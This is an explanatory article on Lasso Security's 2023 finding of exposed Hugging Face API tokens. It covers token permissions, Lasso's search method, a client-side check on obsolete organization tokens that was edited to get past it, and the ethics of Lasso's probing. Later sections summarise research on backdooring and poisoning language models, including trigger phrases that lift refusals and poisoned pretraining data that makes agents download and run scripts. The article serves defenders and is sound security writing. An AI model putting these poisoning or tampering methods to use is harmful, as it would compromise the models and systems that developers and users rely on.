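# Lasso Security's discovery of exposed Hugging Face API tokens, December 2023

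## How Hugging Face tokens work and how Lasso found the leaked ones

In November 2023 Lasso Security, an Israeli startup that sells security products for AI systems, searched public code for access tokens to the Hugging Face Hub. The Hub is a website where organizations and individuals store and share AI models, datasets and demonstration apps. An access token, or API token, is a secret string that lets a program act as the token's owner without a password. Lasso found 1,681 tokens that still worked, and they led to the accounts of 723 organizations. Bar Lanyado (2023) reported the finding on December 4 in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, a post on Lasso's website.

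Some of the tokens let anyone who held them change the files of Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three families of language models that other developers build on. Llama 2 comes from Meta, Bloom from the research collaboration BigScience, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Lasso found the tokens in public view. Their owners had put them there, as Hugging Face pointed out in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*.

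### The Hub and its access tokens

Hugging Face runs the Hub, which by late 2023 held more than 500,000 models and 250,000 datasets. The company also publishes Transformers, an open-source library that lets programmers load a model from the Hub in a line or two of code. Each model or dataset has its own repository, a folder that keeps earlier versions of its files along with the current ones. GitHub, the other site involved, stores program code in the same kind of repository. A repository can be public or private, and only its owner, or members of the organization that owns it, can open a private one.

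Hugging Face's *Organizations* defines an organization as a group of accounts that manage models and datasets together. Meta's Llama organization on the Hub is called meta-llama, and its members work in it from their own personal accounts.

A Hugging Face token is a string that identifies a user's account to the Hub, so that a program, such as a training script running overnight on a rented server, can act for the user without a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* documentation page lists the ways to use one: in place of a password with git, the standard tool for moving files to and from a repository; as a "bearer token" in a web request; or as an argument to one of the company's Python libraries. The Hub looks up the account the token belongs to and carries out the request with that account's permissions, so a stranger with a copy gets the same access as the owner.

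Careful developers keep the token outside the code, for example in a setting on the machine that the program reads when it starts. It is quicker to type the token straight into the script, which makes it a hard-coded secret. Hugging Face's own sample code is written this way, with one line that stores the token (dots replace the secret part) and a second that uses it to load a private model. A beginner who copies the sample and fills in the dots has a working script with a secret in plain text. DailyAI's *API tokens exposed on Huggingface and GitHub a huge risk* attributed the habit to developers getting "a little lazy" and compared it to leaving a house key under the doormat. The comparison is fair about the convenience but understates how easily the token can be found, since public code on GitHub is searchable. The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token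 exposure* noted that the usual advice, OpenAI's for instance, is to keep tokens out of code for this reason.

A hard-coded token does little harm while the script stays on its author's machine, but sharing the project exposes the token. Deleting it from the code afterwards does not help much, because the repository keeps its earlier versions and other people may already have copied the code. The exposure ends when the owner revokes the token in the account settings, which immediately stops every copy from working. Until then, Hugging Face warns, anyone who has the token can read or write the owner's private repositories.

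### What a token can do

What a token can do depends on its own role and on its owner's role in each organization. The owner picks the token's role when creating it. A read token can only open and download files, while a write token can also add, change and delete them. (Hugging Face has since added fine-grained tokens, which work only on named repositories and for named actions.) Each organization's admins control the owner's role in it. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes the roles for groups of repositories inside an organization. A member with the read role can only read. A contributor can create repositories and change only the ones they created. A member with the write role can create repositories in the group and delete or rename any repository there, and an admin can also manage the other members.

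The token gets whatever both settings allow. If "read" counts as less than "write", its access in any one organization is the smaller of two values:

access = min(token's role, owner's role in that organization)

For example, an engineer might have read access in organization A and write access in organization B. A write token created by that engineer can download A's private models but cannot change any files there, because the engineer cannot either. In B, the token can replace a model's files or delete the repository. It also has full write access to the engineer's own repositories. If a read token leaked instead, an attacker could only copy files, even in B.

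| | Organization A (owner may read) | Organization B (owner may write) | Owner's own repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read token | read | read | read |
| Write token | read | read and write | read and write |

An organization's security therefore depends on what each member does elsewhere. If the engineer leaked the token in an unrelated weekend project on a different website, B's repositories are still exposed. A token's access can also grow after it leaks. If the admins of A promote the engineer to the write role, the token in the old script can now write to A.

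One token can give access to several organizations at once. The security company Tenable (2025) later reported a Hugging Face token with privileged permissions in a public project's code, and advised users to treat every model from three separate organizations on the Hub as untrusted until the problem was fixed.

In 2023 Hugging Face also had an older kind of token, the organization token, which belonged to an organization rather than a person. The company had already declared it obsolete. Lasso searched for both kinds.

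### Lasso and the three risks it had in mind

Lasso was less than a year old at the time. CTech's *Lasso Security nets $6 million Seed funding for Gen AI and LLM cybersecurity* names Elad Schulman, Lior Ziv, Ophir Dror and Yuval Abadi as its founders. Lasso launched publicly on November 20, 2023, two weeks before the post about the tokens and in the same month as the search. According to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung backs $6M round for LLM cybersecurity startup Lasso Security* (2023), its product identified which AI tools a company's employees were using, stopped them from typing customers' data into chatbots, and blocked attacks on AI applications the company had built. By September 2026, Lasso had raised more than $37 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Lasso Security launches CPU-only AI guardrail, raises $30M* (2026), and was selling software that checks the outputs and actions of AI applications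 and agents.

The post was both research and advertising for a new company. Lanyado calls the work "groundbreaking" and the number of tokens "unprecedented", and recommends several remedies, including a security product that inspects programmers' editors and code reviews. The finding is still credible, because Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated all the tokens the researcher had detected. The exact totals, however, are Lasso's own figures.

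Lanyado framed the study with three entries from a list that was then only weeks old. OWASP, a nonprofit community best known for its rankings of software security risks, had drawn up a top ten for applications built on large language models. Nearly 500 experts took part; they began with 43 proposed threats and voted the number down. OWASP (2023) published version 1.1 on October 16, with Lasso's co-founder Dror among the named contributors. The three entries are these:

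- Supply-chain vulnerabilities. An application can inherit a weakness from a component that somebody else supplied, and for language models OWASP counts ready-trained models and training data among the components. One of its scenarios has an attacker tamper with a public model so that it produces fake news, then offer it on a marketplace such as Hugging Face.
- Training data poisoning. An attacker alters the data from which a model learns, in order to plant biases, security holes or backdoors (hidden behaviors that the attacker can set off later). The entry covers the data for a model's first training and also the smaller datasets with which developers adapt a finished model to a task.
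- Model theft. Somebody copies a private model without permission. This can happen by way of a break-in to the repository, or more laboriously, by putting a great many questions to the model and training an imitation on its answers.

Tampering with a model on the Hub requires write access to the model's repository, and poisoning a dataset requires write access to the dataset's repository. Stealing the contents of a private repository requires only read access. Leaking a read token is therefore less dangerous than leaking a write token, but it is not harmless.

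None of the ten entries is specifically about leaked tokens, but the one on denial of service includes an example in which an attacker used a leaked administrator's token to change usage limits at the software company Sourcegraph. The omission is reasonable enough, since a leaked token is a very old way of causing the harms on the list. SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using 'Hugging Face' AI Tools Put at Risk* noted that code-hosting sites and security researchers had worried about leaked secrets for years. Lasso showed how much of the AI supply chain was exposed to this common weakness.

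Lanyado objected that OWASP's list had an entry for stolen models but none for stolen datasets, and he proposed renaming the entry "AI Resource Theft". OWASP (2026) released a new edition in September 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new edition still includes supply-chain risks and poisoning but no longer has a separate entry for theft.

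### The search

Lasso searched for tokens using only the search boxes on GitHub and Hugging Face. It began with GitHub, where users can search code by pattern as well as by exact words. A pattern describes the form of a text, such as a fixed beginning followed by a certain number of letters. Hugging Face tokens share a form, so one pattern can match all of them without the searcher knowing any. Anyone with a GitHub account can run this kind of search on public code.

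The first search matched about 2,400 results, but GitHub showed only 100 of them. GitHub limits every code search to 100 results, spread over five pages, and doesn't let users sort them, so a searcher can't see more by listing the oldest results first and then the newest.

Lasso got around the limit of 100 results per search by running narrower searches, one for each possible pair of letters at the start of the token's secret part. With 26 letters in each position, there are 26 × 26 = 676 pairs. Tokens are random strings, so the 2,400 results should be spread fairly evenly across the pairs, which comes to 2,400 ÷ 676, or about 3.6 results per search. That is far below the limit, so the 676 searches together return all 2,400 results.

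With one letter, the 26 searches would have averaged about 92 results each (2,400 ÷ 26), just under the limit of 100. With ordinary random variation, around five of them would have exceeded the limit and lost some results. The second letter removes this problem and adds only a few hundred searches, which a script can easily run.

The 2,400 results are not a count of working tokens, because the same token can appear in several files, one file can contain several tokens, and many tokens in old code no longer work. The figure also excludes anything from the Hub, which Lasso searched separately.

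Searching the Hub was harder. Its search accepted only plain text, not patterns, and matched it loosely. When Lasso searched for the beginning of a token plus two particular letters, it got back strings that contained only one of the two letters, in either position. The team adjusted its method and scanned again, though Lanyado does not say how.

The 1,681 tokens Lasso found are better read as a minimum. Lanyado writes that Lasso found "all of the tokens" on both platforms, which is too strong, at least for GitHub. Splitting a search recovers everything the search engine has indexed, but GitHub does not index everything. According to its current documentation, GitHub does not support exhaustive search and leaves out files above 350 kilobytes, some very large repositories, and every branch of a project except the main one (a branch is a parallel version on which developers try out changes).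 Lasso's search also did not cover tokens pasted into other websites.

### The "whoami" check

A string in the right format could be a live token, a revoked one or a made-up example, and it is impossible to know which from the string alone. Lasso checked each one with a Hub function called "whoami", which programmers normally use to confirm that their program has signed in to the right account. The function returns an error if the token is invalid. For each live token, Lasso received the owner's username and email address, the token's permissions, and the organizations the owner belonged to, along with the owner's permissions in each.

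That single reply contains both inputs to the permission rule, so Lasso could work out what each token was able to read or change without opening a repository. Lasso could also contact the owners, which is how Lanyado says it used the email addresses. The reply would have been just as useful to an attacker, because it links an anonymous string in a forgotten script to a named person, their employer and a list of possible targets.

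Lasso first used the tokens in this check. It mapped all the users and their permissions from the replies, then listed every model and dataset, public or private, that the tokens could access.

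## What the tokens gave access to and how they were revoked

Most of the tokens gave less access than the press coverage suggested, but a small number could change organizations' content on the Hugging Face Hub. Three of those organizations owned language models with millions of downloads.

### The counts

Lanyado gives the number of tokens as more than 1,500 in the headline, "thousands" in the opening paragraph and 1,681 in the results. The last figure is the most reliable because it counts only tokens that passed the "whoami" check. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* followed the headline and reported at least 1,500.

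The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. Some of that access was read-only, so Lasso could not have tampered with all of them. TechTarget mistakenly wrote that the tokens also gave access to the organizations' GitHub repositories. Some of the tokens were exposed on GitHub, but a Hugging Face token only identifies an account to the Hugging Face Hub.

Lanyado then reports that 655 "users' tokens" had write permission. If he took the 655 from the full set of 1,681, about 39% of the tokens could write and the other 1,026 could only read. (His sentence begins with "among these accounts", so he may have counted only tokens whose owners belonged to an organization. In that case more than 655 tokens could write.)

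Several outlets confused the number of these tokens with the number of organizations. TechTarget reported that the tokens belonged to 655 organizations. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to "over 600 accounts" belonging to organizations such as Google and Meta. BankInfoSecurity's *API Flaws Put AI Models at Risk of Data Poisoning* (2023) stated that the vast majority of the 723 accounts had write permission. That claim appears to come from dividing 655 by 723, which gives 91%, but 655 is a count of people's tokens and 723 is a count of organizations. The two can't be compared this way because one person's write token may give access to several organizations or none.

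The most important number for supply-chain attacks is 77, but it is also the least clear. Lanyado says only that the write permissions applied, for "77 of them", to "various organizations". Grammatically, "them" refers to the tokens, so 77 tokens could write to at least one organization. The other 578 tokens with write permissions could write only to their owners' own repositories, because the owners belonged to no organization or had only the read role in any they had joined. This reading fits how the Hub combines permissions, and it means that only 4.6% of the working tokens (77 of 1,681) could change anything in an organization.

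The number of organizations that those 77 tokens could write to is unknown, since one token may reach several organizations and several tokens may reach the same one. Lanyado claims full control only for "several prominent companies", which a handful of the tokens could have provided, and the only change he reports making is creating a new repository. CloudTweaks (2023), republishing a VentureBeat report by Louis Columbus, went further and said that all 77 tokens gave full control over prominent companies' repositories. SC Magazine wrote that Lasso had used the tokens to take over major firms' repositories.

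Lasso also had write access to 14 datasets, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Lanyado does not name them. The 14 are probably just the popular ones, since the owners of 655 write tokens likely had many more datasets between them.

Reading required less permission than writing, so the figures for possible theft are much larger. Lanyado writes that Lasso was able to "steal" (his quotation marks) more than 10,000 private models. Lasso had listed these models, and both BankInfoSecurity and CloudTweaks understood the figure as the number it could have taken. Lanyado adds that the models were "associated with" more than 2,500 datasets. He treats this as an example of dataset theft but does not say how many of the datasets were private.

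The models' value is also hard to judge from the count, because a private repository can hold a company's unreleased product or a student's abandoned exercise. As an example of the upper end, the head of one startup told VentureBeat that it spent $65,000 to $75,000 a month on rented computing to train its models.

### Access by organization

Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that Lasso had reached tokens from nearly all the top technology companies and gained full control over some of them. The companies appear side by side in most reports of the event, as if they had all been equally exposed. Lasso's statements about them differ a good deal:

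| Organization | Access Lasso described | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 2) | read and write | Lanyado's post, with a new repository as proof |
| BigScience (Bloom) | read and write | Lanyado's post |
| EleutherAI (Pythia) | read and write | Lanyado's post |
| Hugging Face itself | "full access" | Lanyado's list of key findings |
| Google | read, and create new repositories | Lanyado's comments to BankInfoSecurity |
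| Microsoft | read | Lanyado's post, with the download of a private model as proof |

VMware, a maker of business software, was also among the exposed companies, but the text of the post does not describe what its token could do.

Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that the Google token had the contributor role, which falls between read and write access. An attacker could have copied Google's private data or published a new malicious model under Google's name, but could not have altered Google's existing models on the Hub.

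To demonstrate its access to Meta's organization, Lasso searched meta-llama for a model named "test" and found none. It then created a model repository with that name, which appeared when Lasso searched again.

Lanyado claims more for the "test" repository than it proves. It shows that Lasso could publish in Meta's name, but not that it could alter Llama 2, because a contributor can create a repository too, as the Google token shows. The owner's role listed in the "whoami" reply is better evidence, and Lanyado's statement that Lasso had both read and write permissions for Llama 2 presumably rests on that reply. Lasso could have settled the question by changing one of Llama 2's real files, but that would have been the tampering it was warning about.

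### Organization tokens that could still read

The Microsoft download depended on a separate weakness. Hugging Face had already declared its organization tokens obsolete, and the login function in its Python library checked each token's type and rejected organization tokens. *Login and logout*, a Hugging Face documentation page for an older version of the library, lists the resulting error and states that only personal tokens are valid.

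SecurityWeek reported that Hugging Face deprecated these tokens during Lasso's investigation. But according to Lanyado, the announcement and the block in the library were already there when Lasso came across them, and they made the team curious.

The library's check ran on the user's own computer, so the user could edit it. Lasso made small changes to the login function and tried the organization tokens it had found. Hugging Face's servers no longer accepted them for writing but still accepted them for reading, and Lasso used one to download a private model that belonged to Microsoft. To block the old tokens completely, Hugging Face had to refuse them for reading on its servers too.

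Even an organization that had followed the news could easily have underestimated the danger of an old token in a forgotten script. Hugging Face had declared that type of token obsolete, and anyone who tested one in the usual way, by logging in through Hugging Face's own library, would have got an error and might well have left the token where it was.

This was the only flaw in Hugging Face's software that Lasso reported. The leaked personal tokens worked as Hugging Face had designed them to. BankInfoSecurity conflated the flaw with the leak when it blamed "API flaws" for the exposure and wrote that Hugging Face had "fixed the vulnerability". The fix stopped organization tokens from reading, but the personal tokens, including those that could write to Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, still had to be revoked.

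### Notices and revocations

Lasso wrote to all the users and organizations whose tokens it had found. It asked them to respond and recommended that they revoke the tokens and delete them from their repositories. It also told Hugging Face about the organization tokens.

According to Lanyado, Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware were among the owners that revoked their tokens and took down the code containing them the day Lasso contacted them. Hugging Face then changed the Hub so that organization tokens no longer gave read access. Lanyado gives no dates for these steps, but the search took place in November and he described the fix as complete when he published on December 4.

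Emailing owners does not guarantee that every token is revoked, because someone has to read the email. Tenable had this problem with the privileged token it found in 2025. It asked the project for a security contact on April 14 and May 2, and wrote again on May 12. It finally filed a proposed change to the project's code on GitHub, hoping the maintainers would notice it. No official fix was available when Tenable published its warning.

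Some owners had not responded to Lasso, but Hugging Face told TechTarget that it had invalidated every token the researcher had detected. Its statement does not give a date, so some tokens may have kept working for days after Lasso's first emails. But by the time the press reported the story, Lanyado's much-quoted line that "we now possess the capability to manipulate existing models" was out of date.

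Revoking a token stops it from working but doesn't undo anything already done with it. Lanyado does not say how long the tokens had been public, or whether anyone else had used them before Lasso did. Columbus may well be right that Hugging Face dodged a bullet, but that assumes nobody had run the same simple search earlier.

### Who should have caught the tokens

Hugging Face and Lasso disagreed about who was at fault. Hugging Face told TechTarget that the leak was "due to users posting their tokens" on the Hub, GitHub and other sites, and advised users not to publish tokens on any code-hosting site. TechTarget's reporter thought Hugging Face was mainly blaming its customers. Lanyado wrote that Hugging Face and similar platforms "aren't taking active actions" to protect users whose tokens had leaked. He wanted Hugging Face to scan public code constantly and either revoke the tokens it found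 or notify their owners.

Hugging Face was right about the cause. Nobody broke into its systems to get the tokens, and *Some Models Pose Security Risk* says that security problems on the site typically begin when users accidentally expose their own information. The same article notes that Hugging Face usually flags a suspicious model without removing it, and that users download at their own risk. A policy of leaving owners to deal with leaked tokens would be consistent with that approach.

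Lasso had the better argument about prevention. Telling users to be careful had not worked even at companies with large security departments. Lanyado told BankInfoSecurity that Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware had not known that their tokens were public. They probably couldn't have known, since an employee can paste a personal token into a project that the employer has never heard of. Hugging Face was much better placed to find out, because it knew the format of its tokens and could tell at once whether one was live. It could also revoke any of them. Some of the tokens were on the Hub itself, which Hugging Face could have searched without outside help.

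Lanyado took GitHub as the example to follow. It revokes its own tokens when somebody puts one in a public repository or gist (a short piece of shared code). By 2023, GitHub had also been automatically scanning for other companies' tokens for years. Hutchings (2019), a director of product management there, announced that GitHub had identified one billion possible tokens and sent them to the companies that had issued them. Five more companies, including Dropbox and Discord, had just joined the scheme.

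A fair objection to automatic revocation is that it breaks working programs. If a company's product used a leaked token to load a private model, the product would fail without warning. Lanyado allowed for this by offering notification as an alternative. For a token that can write to a widely used model, though, a sudden failure is clearly less harmful than leaving the token active.

Lasso and Hugging Face agreed more on remedies than on blame. Lanyado also told developers to stop hard-coding tokens, which was roughly Hugging Face's own advice. Hugging Face said it was working with GitHub and other platforms to keep valid tokens out of public repositories, giving companies finer control over what their tokens could do, and improving its detection of malicious behavior. Lasso had a commercial reason to press the point because it sold security products, but Hugging Face could carry out Lasso's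 main recommendation without buying anything from the company.

Columbus proposed going further by giving every token a unique identity, continually checking what each one may do, and requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). Multi-factor authentication would have done little here, because anyone who holds a working token can use it without logging in. Limiting each token to the repositories it needs would have helped much more.

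### How far the researchers went

Lasso did all this with other people's tokens, and Lanyado mentions no permission from the owners. Companies that publish rules for outside security researchers commonly ask them to do only what is needed to confirm a weakness and not to copy other people's data. The "whoami" check fits within such rules reasonably well. It changes nothing, and Lasso needed it to tell working tokens from invalid ones and to learn whom to warn.

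The "test" repository is harder to justify. Lasso created it in Meta's account even though the "whoami" reply had already listed the token's permissions. In Lasso's defense, listed permissions do not always work, as the organization tokens had shown. Creating the repository also left Meta's existing models unchanged, and a screenshot of a new model inside Meta's organization probably persuaded more readers than a line of account data would have.

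Downloading Microsoft's model went further than necessary. Lasso had to try the organization tokens to show that they still worked, because Hugging Face had declared them obsolete. But models on the Hub usually come with a short configuration file, and fetching only that file from the private repository would have proved the same flaw without giving Lasso a copy of the model.

Lasso warned the owners and Hugging Face before publishing, and waited until the flaw in the organization tokens was closed. Hugging Face's statement, as TechTarget quoted it, contains no complaint about the researchers' methods. Lanyado does not say whether Lasso deleted its copy of Microsoft's model, or who removed the "test" repository from Meta's organization.

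## What an attacker could have done

Lasso created one repository and downloaded one private model. An attacker with the same tokens could have replaced a popular model's files, planted examples in a dataset, or copied private work in bulk.

### Tampering with a model

Lasso had write access to Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia. An attacker with the same access could have replaced a model file with an altered one of the same name, which the Hub would then have offered as the latest version. A program that loads a model through the Transformers library gets the latest version unless the programmer specifies another. A clean copy downloaded earlier would have given little protection, because the library normally checks the Hub for changes when it loads a model and downloads any new file.

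The repository's history would have listed the upload under the name of the employee whose token had leaked. A colleague might have noticed it, but a small update that appears to come from a teammate is easy to overlook.

The most direct attack is to hide code in a model file. Developers long stored a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can call a function with arguments from the file. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) demonstrated the attack in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, using a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. They added a step that runs an operating system command as soon as somebody loads the model. Their command only listed the files in a folder, but an attacker could use one that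 steals passwords.

PyTorch, the software behind most language models, used a format built on pickle. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loading function by default accepts only functions on an approved list. The Hub scans for suspicious pickle files, but flagging them was the best Hugging Face could do, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

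Hugging Face therefore built a replacement called safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file in this format starts with a header of at most 100 MB that describes the blocks of numbers making up the rest of the file. A program that reads the file copies the numbers into memory and never calls a function that the file names, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command.

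The security company Trail of Bits audited the library and reported the results in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, May 2023). According to EleutherAI's summary, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find that missing checks allowed files that are valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this.

Safetensors was available months before Lasso's search, but it would not have stopped an attacker who had write access. The Transformers library loaded a safetensors file if it found one and otherwise fell back on pickle, so the attacker could have replaced the safetensors file with a pickle file. Only users who had set the library to accept only safetensors would have got an error.

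Some repositories also contain Python files that define an unusual model's structure, and these can hold malicious code whatever format the weights are in. Transformers runs them only if the user has switched on an option called trust_remote_code. Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia didn't need this option, so custom code would have run only for users who left it on out of habit.

Safetensors doesn't protect against altered weights, because the format doesn't check whether they are the ones the developer trained. An attacker could download Llama 2, train it a little further on examples of bad behavior, and upload the result as a valid safetensors file.

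Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, carried out the training step of such an attack on a later Llama model. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor, so a user who ran those tests would not have detected it.

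Altering a model's weights takes more skill and computing power than adding malicious code to a pickle file, and the harm is limited to what the model's output can affect. In 2023, that output was mostly text for people to read. But virus scanners can't detect altered weights, so the change could have stayed in place much longer.

### Poisoning a dataset

Lasso could also write to 14 popular datasets. An attacker's changes to one would have mattered only if a developer then downloaded the changed version, trained a model on it and put that model to use. Models already trained would have been unaffected. The attacker would have had no control over what other data the developer mixed in, or over any later training.

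The number of planted examples matters because a developer is more likely to notice a large change. Researchers had usually expressed this number as a share of the training data, which implies that bigger models need more poisoned examples because their training sets are bigger. Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They trained every size on about 20 word pieces (the short strings into which a language model splits text) per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

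The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word pieces. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 word pieces, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poison's share of its training data was

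250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. In fine-tuning, success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The figure of 250 does not apply to every kind of attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also planted a backdoor that made a partly trained Pythia model switch from English to German, and its effect slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

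In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful behavior would survive further training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion word pieces, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing the word "anthropic" call for downloading and running a certain script. For 92.7% of requests with such a path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

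In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was 1.4%. Hu and colleagues tested the more effective trigger only with the full set of about 500,000 poisoned documents, so it is still unclear how few would be enough for a reliable attack of this kind.

Other work complicates the rule that only the number of poisoned examples counts. In *Phantom Transfer*'s (2026) fine-tuning attack, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share decided the outcome. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen the poison. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary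 lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of examples on its own could therefore miss a real attack.

Later training can also undo the damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers disabled a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of training.

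An attacker with write access could have added as many examples as they liked to the 14 datasets, so these numbers matter mainly for detection. Someone browsing the data would probably miss a few hundred planted rows among millions. The rows would be much easier to find by comparing the new version with an earlier one, which the Hub keeps, but someone would first need a reason to make that comparison.

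### Copying private models and datasets

An attacker needed only read access to steal private models. Downloading the files would have left the repository unchanged, so the owner would have seen no difference in it. Lasso could reach at least 10,000 private models, and an attacker could have taken any number of them before the owners revoked their tokens. Owners could have limited the loss by giving each member access only to the repositories that member worked on.

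A stolen model can save a competitor the cost of training one. It also lets an attacker work out in private which inputs make the model misbehave, and then use them on the company's product. The theft of a dataset may be worse, since a company can train another model but can't make customers' messages or medical records private again. Lanyado does not say whether any of the datasets contained such material.

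The danger for Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia was that an attacker would change the files that developers were already downloading. Stealing the models would have gained an attacker little, because Bloom and Pythia were public and Meta was already giving Llama 2's weights to developers who accepted its license.

### Were millions of users at risk?

Lanyado wrote in the post's headline that the leak left "millions of Meta-Llama, Bloom, and Pythia users vulnerable", and TechRadar repeated the number in its own headline. The evidence given is that the three organizations owned models with millions of downloads.

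Downloads are a poor measure of users. One company's test server may fetch the same model hundreds of times a month, while another company downloads it once and serves a million customers. Casey and colleagues point out that the Hub's figures cover only the previous 30 days. More importantly, nobody who downloaded a model before the tampering and never updated it would have received the bad file. A rough estimate of the downloads affected is

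monthly downloads × (hours until removal ÷ 720) × share of downloads without a fixed version

If a model had a million downloads a month and all its users accepted the latest version, a tampered file would affect about 2,800 downloads if the owner removed it after two hours, and about 333,000 if the owner removed it after ten days. To reach millions of people, an attacker would have needed to go undetected for weeks, or to tamper with a model used in a product with a very large number of customers. Altered weights might have gone undetected that long, but malicious code in a popular model probably would not have.

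Lasso's evidence suggests that anyone who found the right token could have replaced the file people received when they downloaded Llama 2. Lasso did not alter any existing model itself, and it reported no misuse by anyone else.

### The LiteLLM key

A case from 2026 gives some idea of what happens when an attacker gets to a leaked key first. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use more than 100 language models through one interface. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that on May 27 a configuration file in a public GitHub repository owned by the company behind LiteLLM exposed the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

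An attacker used the key on October 10, 136 days after the leak. The internal system held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had full access to all its repositories. The attacker used that token to steal tokens from two engineers.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), on October 21 the attacker pointed LiteLLM's release system at a lookalike repository under the name "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account locked to a device in its office, but it had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster.

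The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at 11:39 UTC on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Martin also writes of "tens of thousands of users", which equates downloads with users, much as the coverage of Lasso's finding did. The package stole passwords and keys, and within four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was trying out victims' Amazon cloud accounts. When Martin's article appeared on October 26, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

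This attack used a key other than a Hugging Face token and changed a software package rather than a model. It still supports Lasso's warning that an accidentally published secret can lead to a malicious release, even after its owner has taken the file down. It also shows that a malicious release can be downloaded many times even if it is removed quickly. Attacking a Hub model would have been easier in one respect, because someone with a write token can change the model's files directly, without redirecting a release system or faking a second approval.

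### What users of models can do

People who download models can refuse a tampered file, even though they can't revoke other people's tokens. The table covers cases where the user started with a clean version and the publisher keeps its signing key out of the attacker's reach.

| Attack | Fix the exact version | Accept only safetensors | Refuse custom code | Verify a signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
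| Hidden code in a pickle file | stops it | stops it | no effect | stops it |
| Malicious custom code | stops it | no effect | stops it | stops it, if the signature covers the code |
| Altered weights | stops it | no effect | no effect | stops it |
| Changed dataset | stops it | no effect | no effect | stops it, if the publisher signs the dataset |

Each version of a repository on the Hub has a commit hash, a long string that depends on the contents of the files. Transformers lets a programmer request a model by this hash. If an attacker replaces a file, the new version gets a new hash, and a program that requests the old hash keeps loading the old version. Requesting a name such as "main" doesn't give this protection, because anyone with write access can change which version the name refers to.

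The LiteLLM attack worked similarly. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), lists as affected anyone who installed the package without fixing a version, or ran ready-made copies with labels such as "latest", while the malicious release was available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on a separate attack in March 2026 noted that one way of deploying the tool used fixed versions of its components and did not rely on the malicious packages. However, users who fix a version no longer receive security updates automatically.

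A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a secret signing key and that nobody has changed it since. If Meta had signed Llama 2 with a key that it kept off the Hub, a file uploaded with a leaked Hugging Face token would have failed the check. Signing works only if the attacker can't also use the signing system. LiteLLM acknowledged that its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature gave no warning. In November LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, which leaves no long-lived key to steal. That change alone would not have helped in October, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that did the signing.

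Refusing custom code is easiest, because Transformers does so by default. A user who needs a model that comes with its own code should read the code and also pin its version. Otherwise, an attacker can replace the code after the review.

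## How token protection has changed and what still leaks

Since Lasso's search, Hugging Face has added protection at almost every stage of a token's life, but users still leak tokens. In 2026, Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens in public datasets on the Hub, 237 of them with write access.

### From creation to revocation

The table lists the main controls in the order in which a token meets them.

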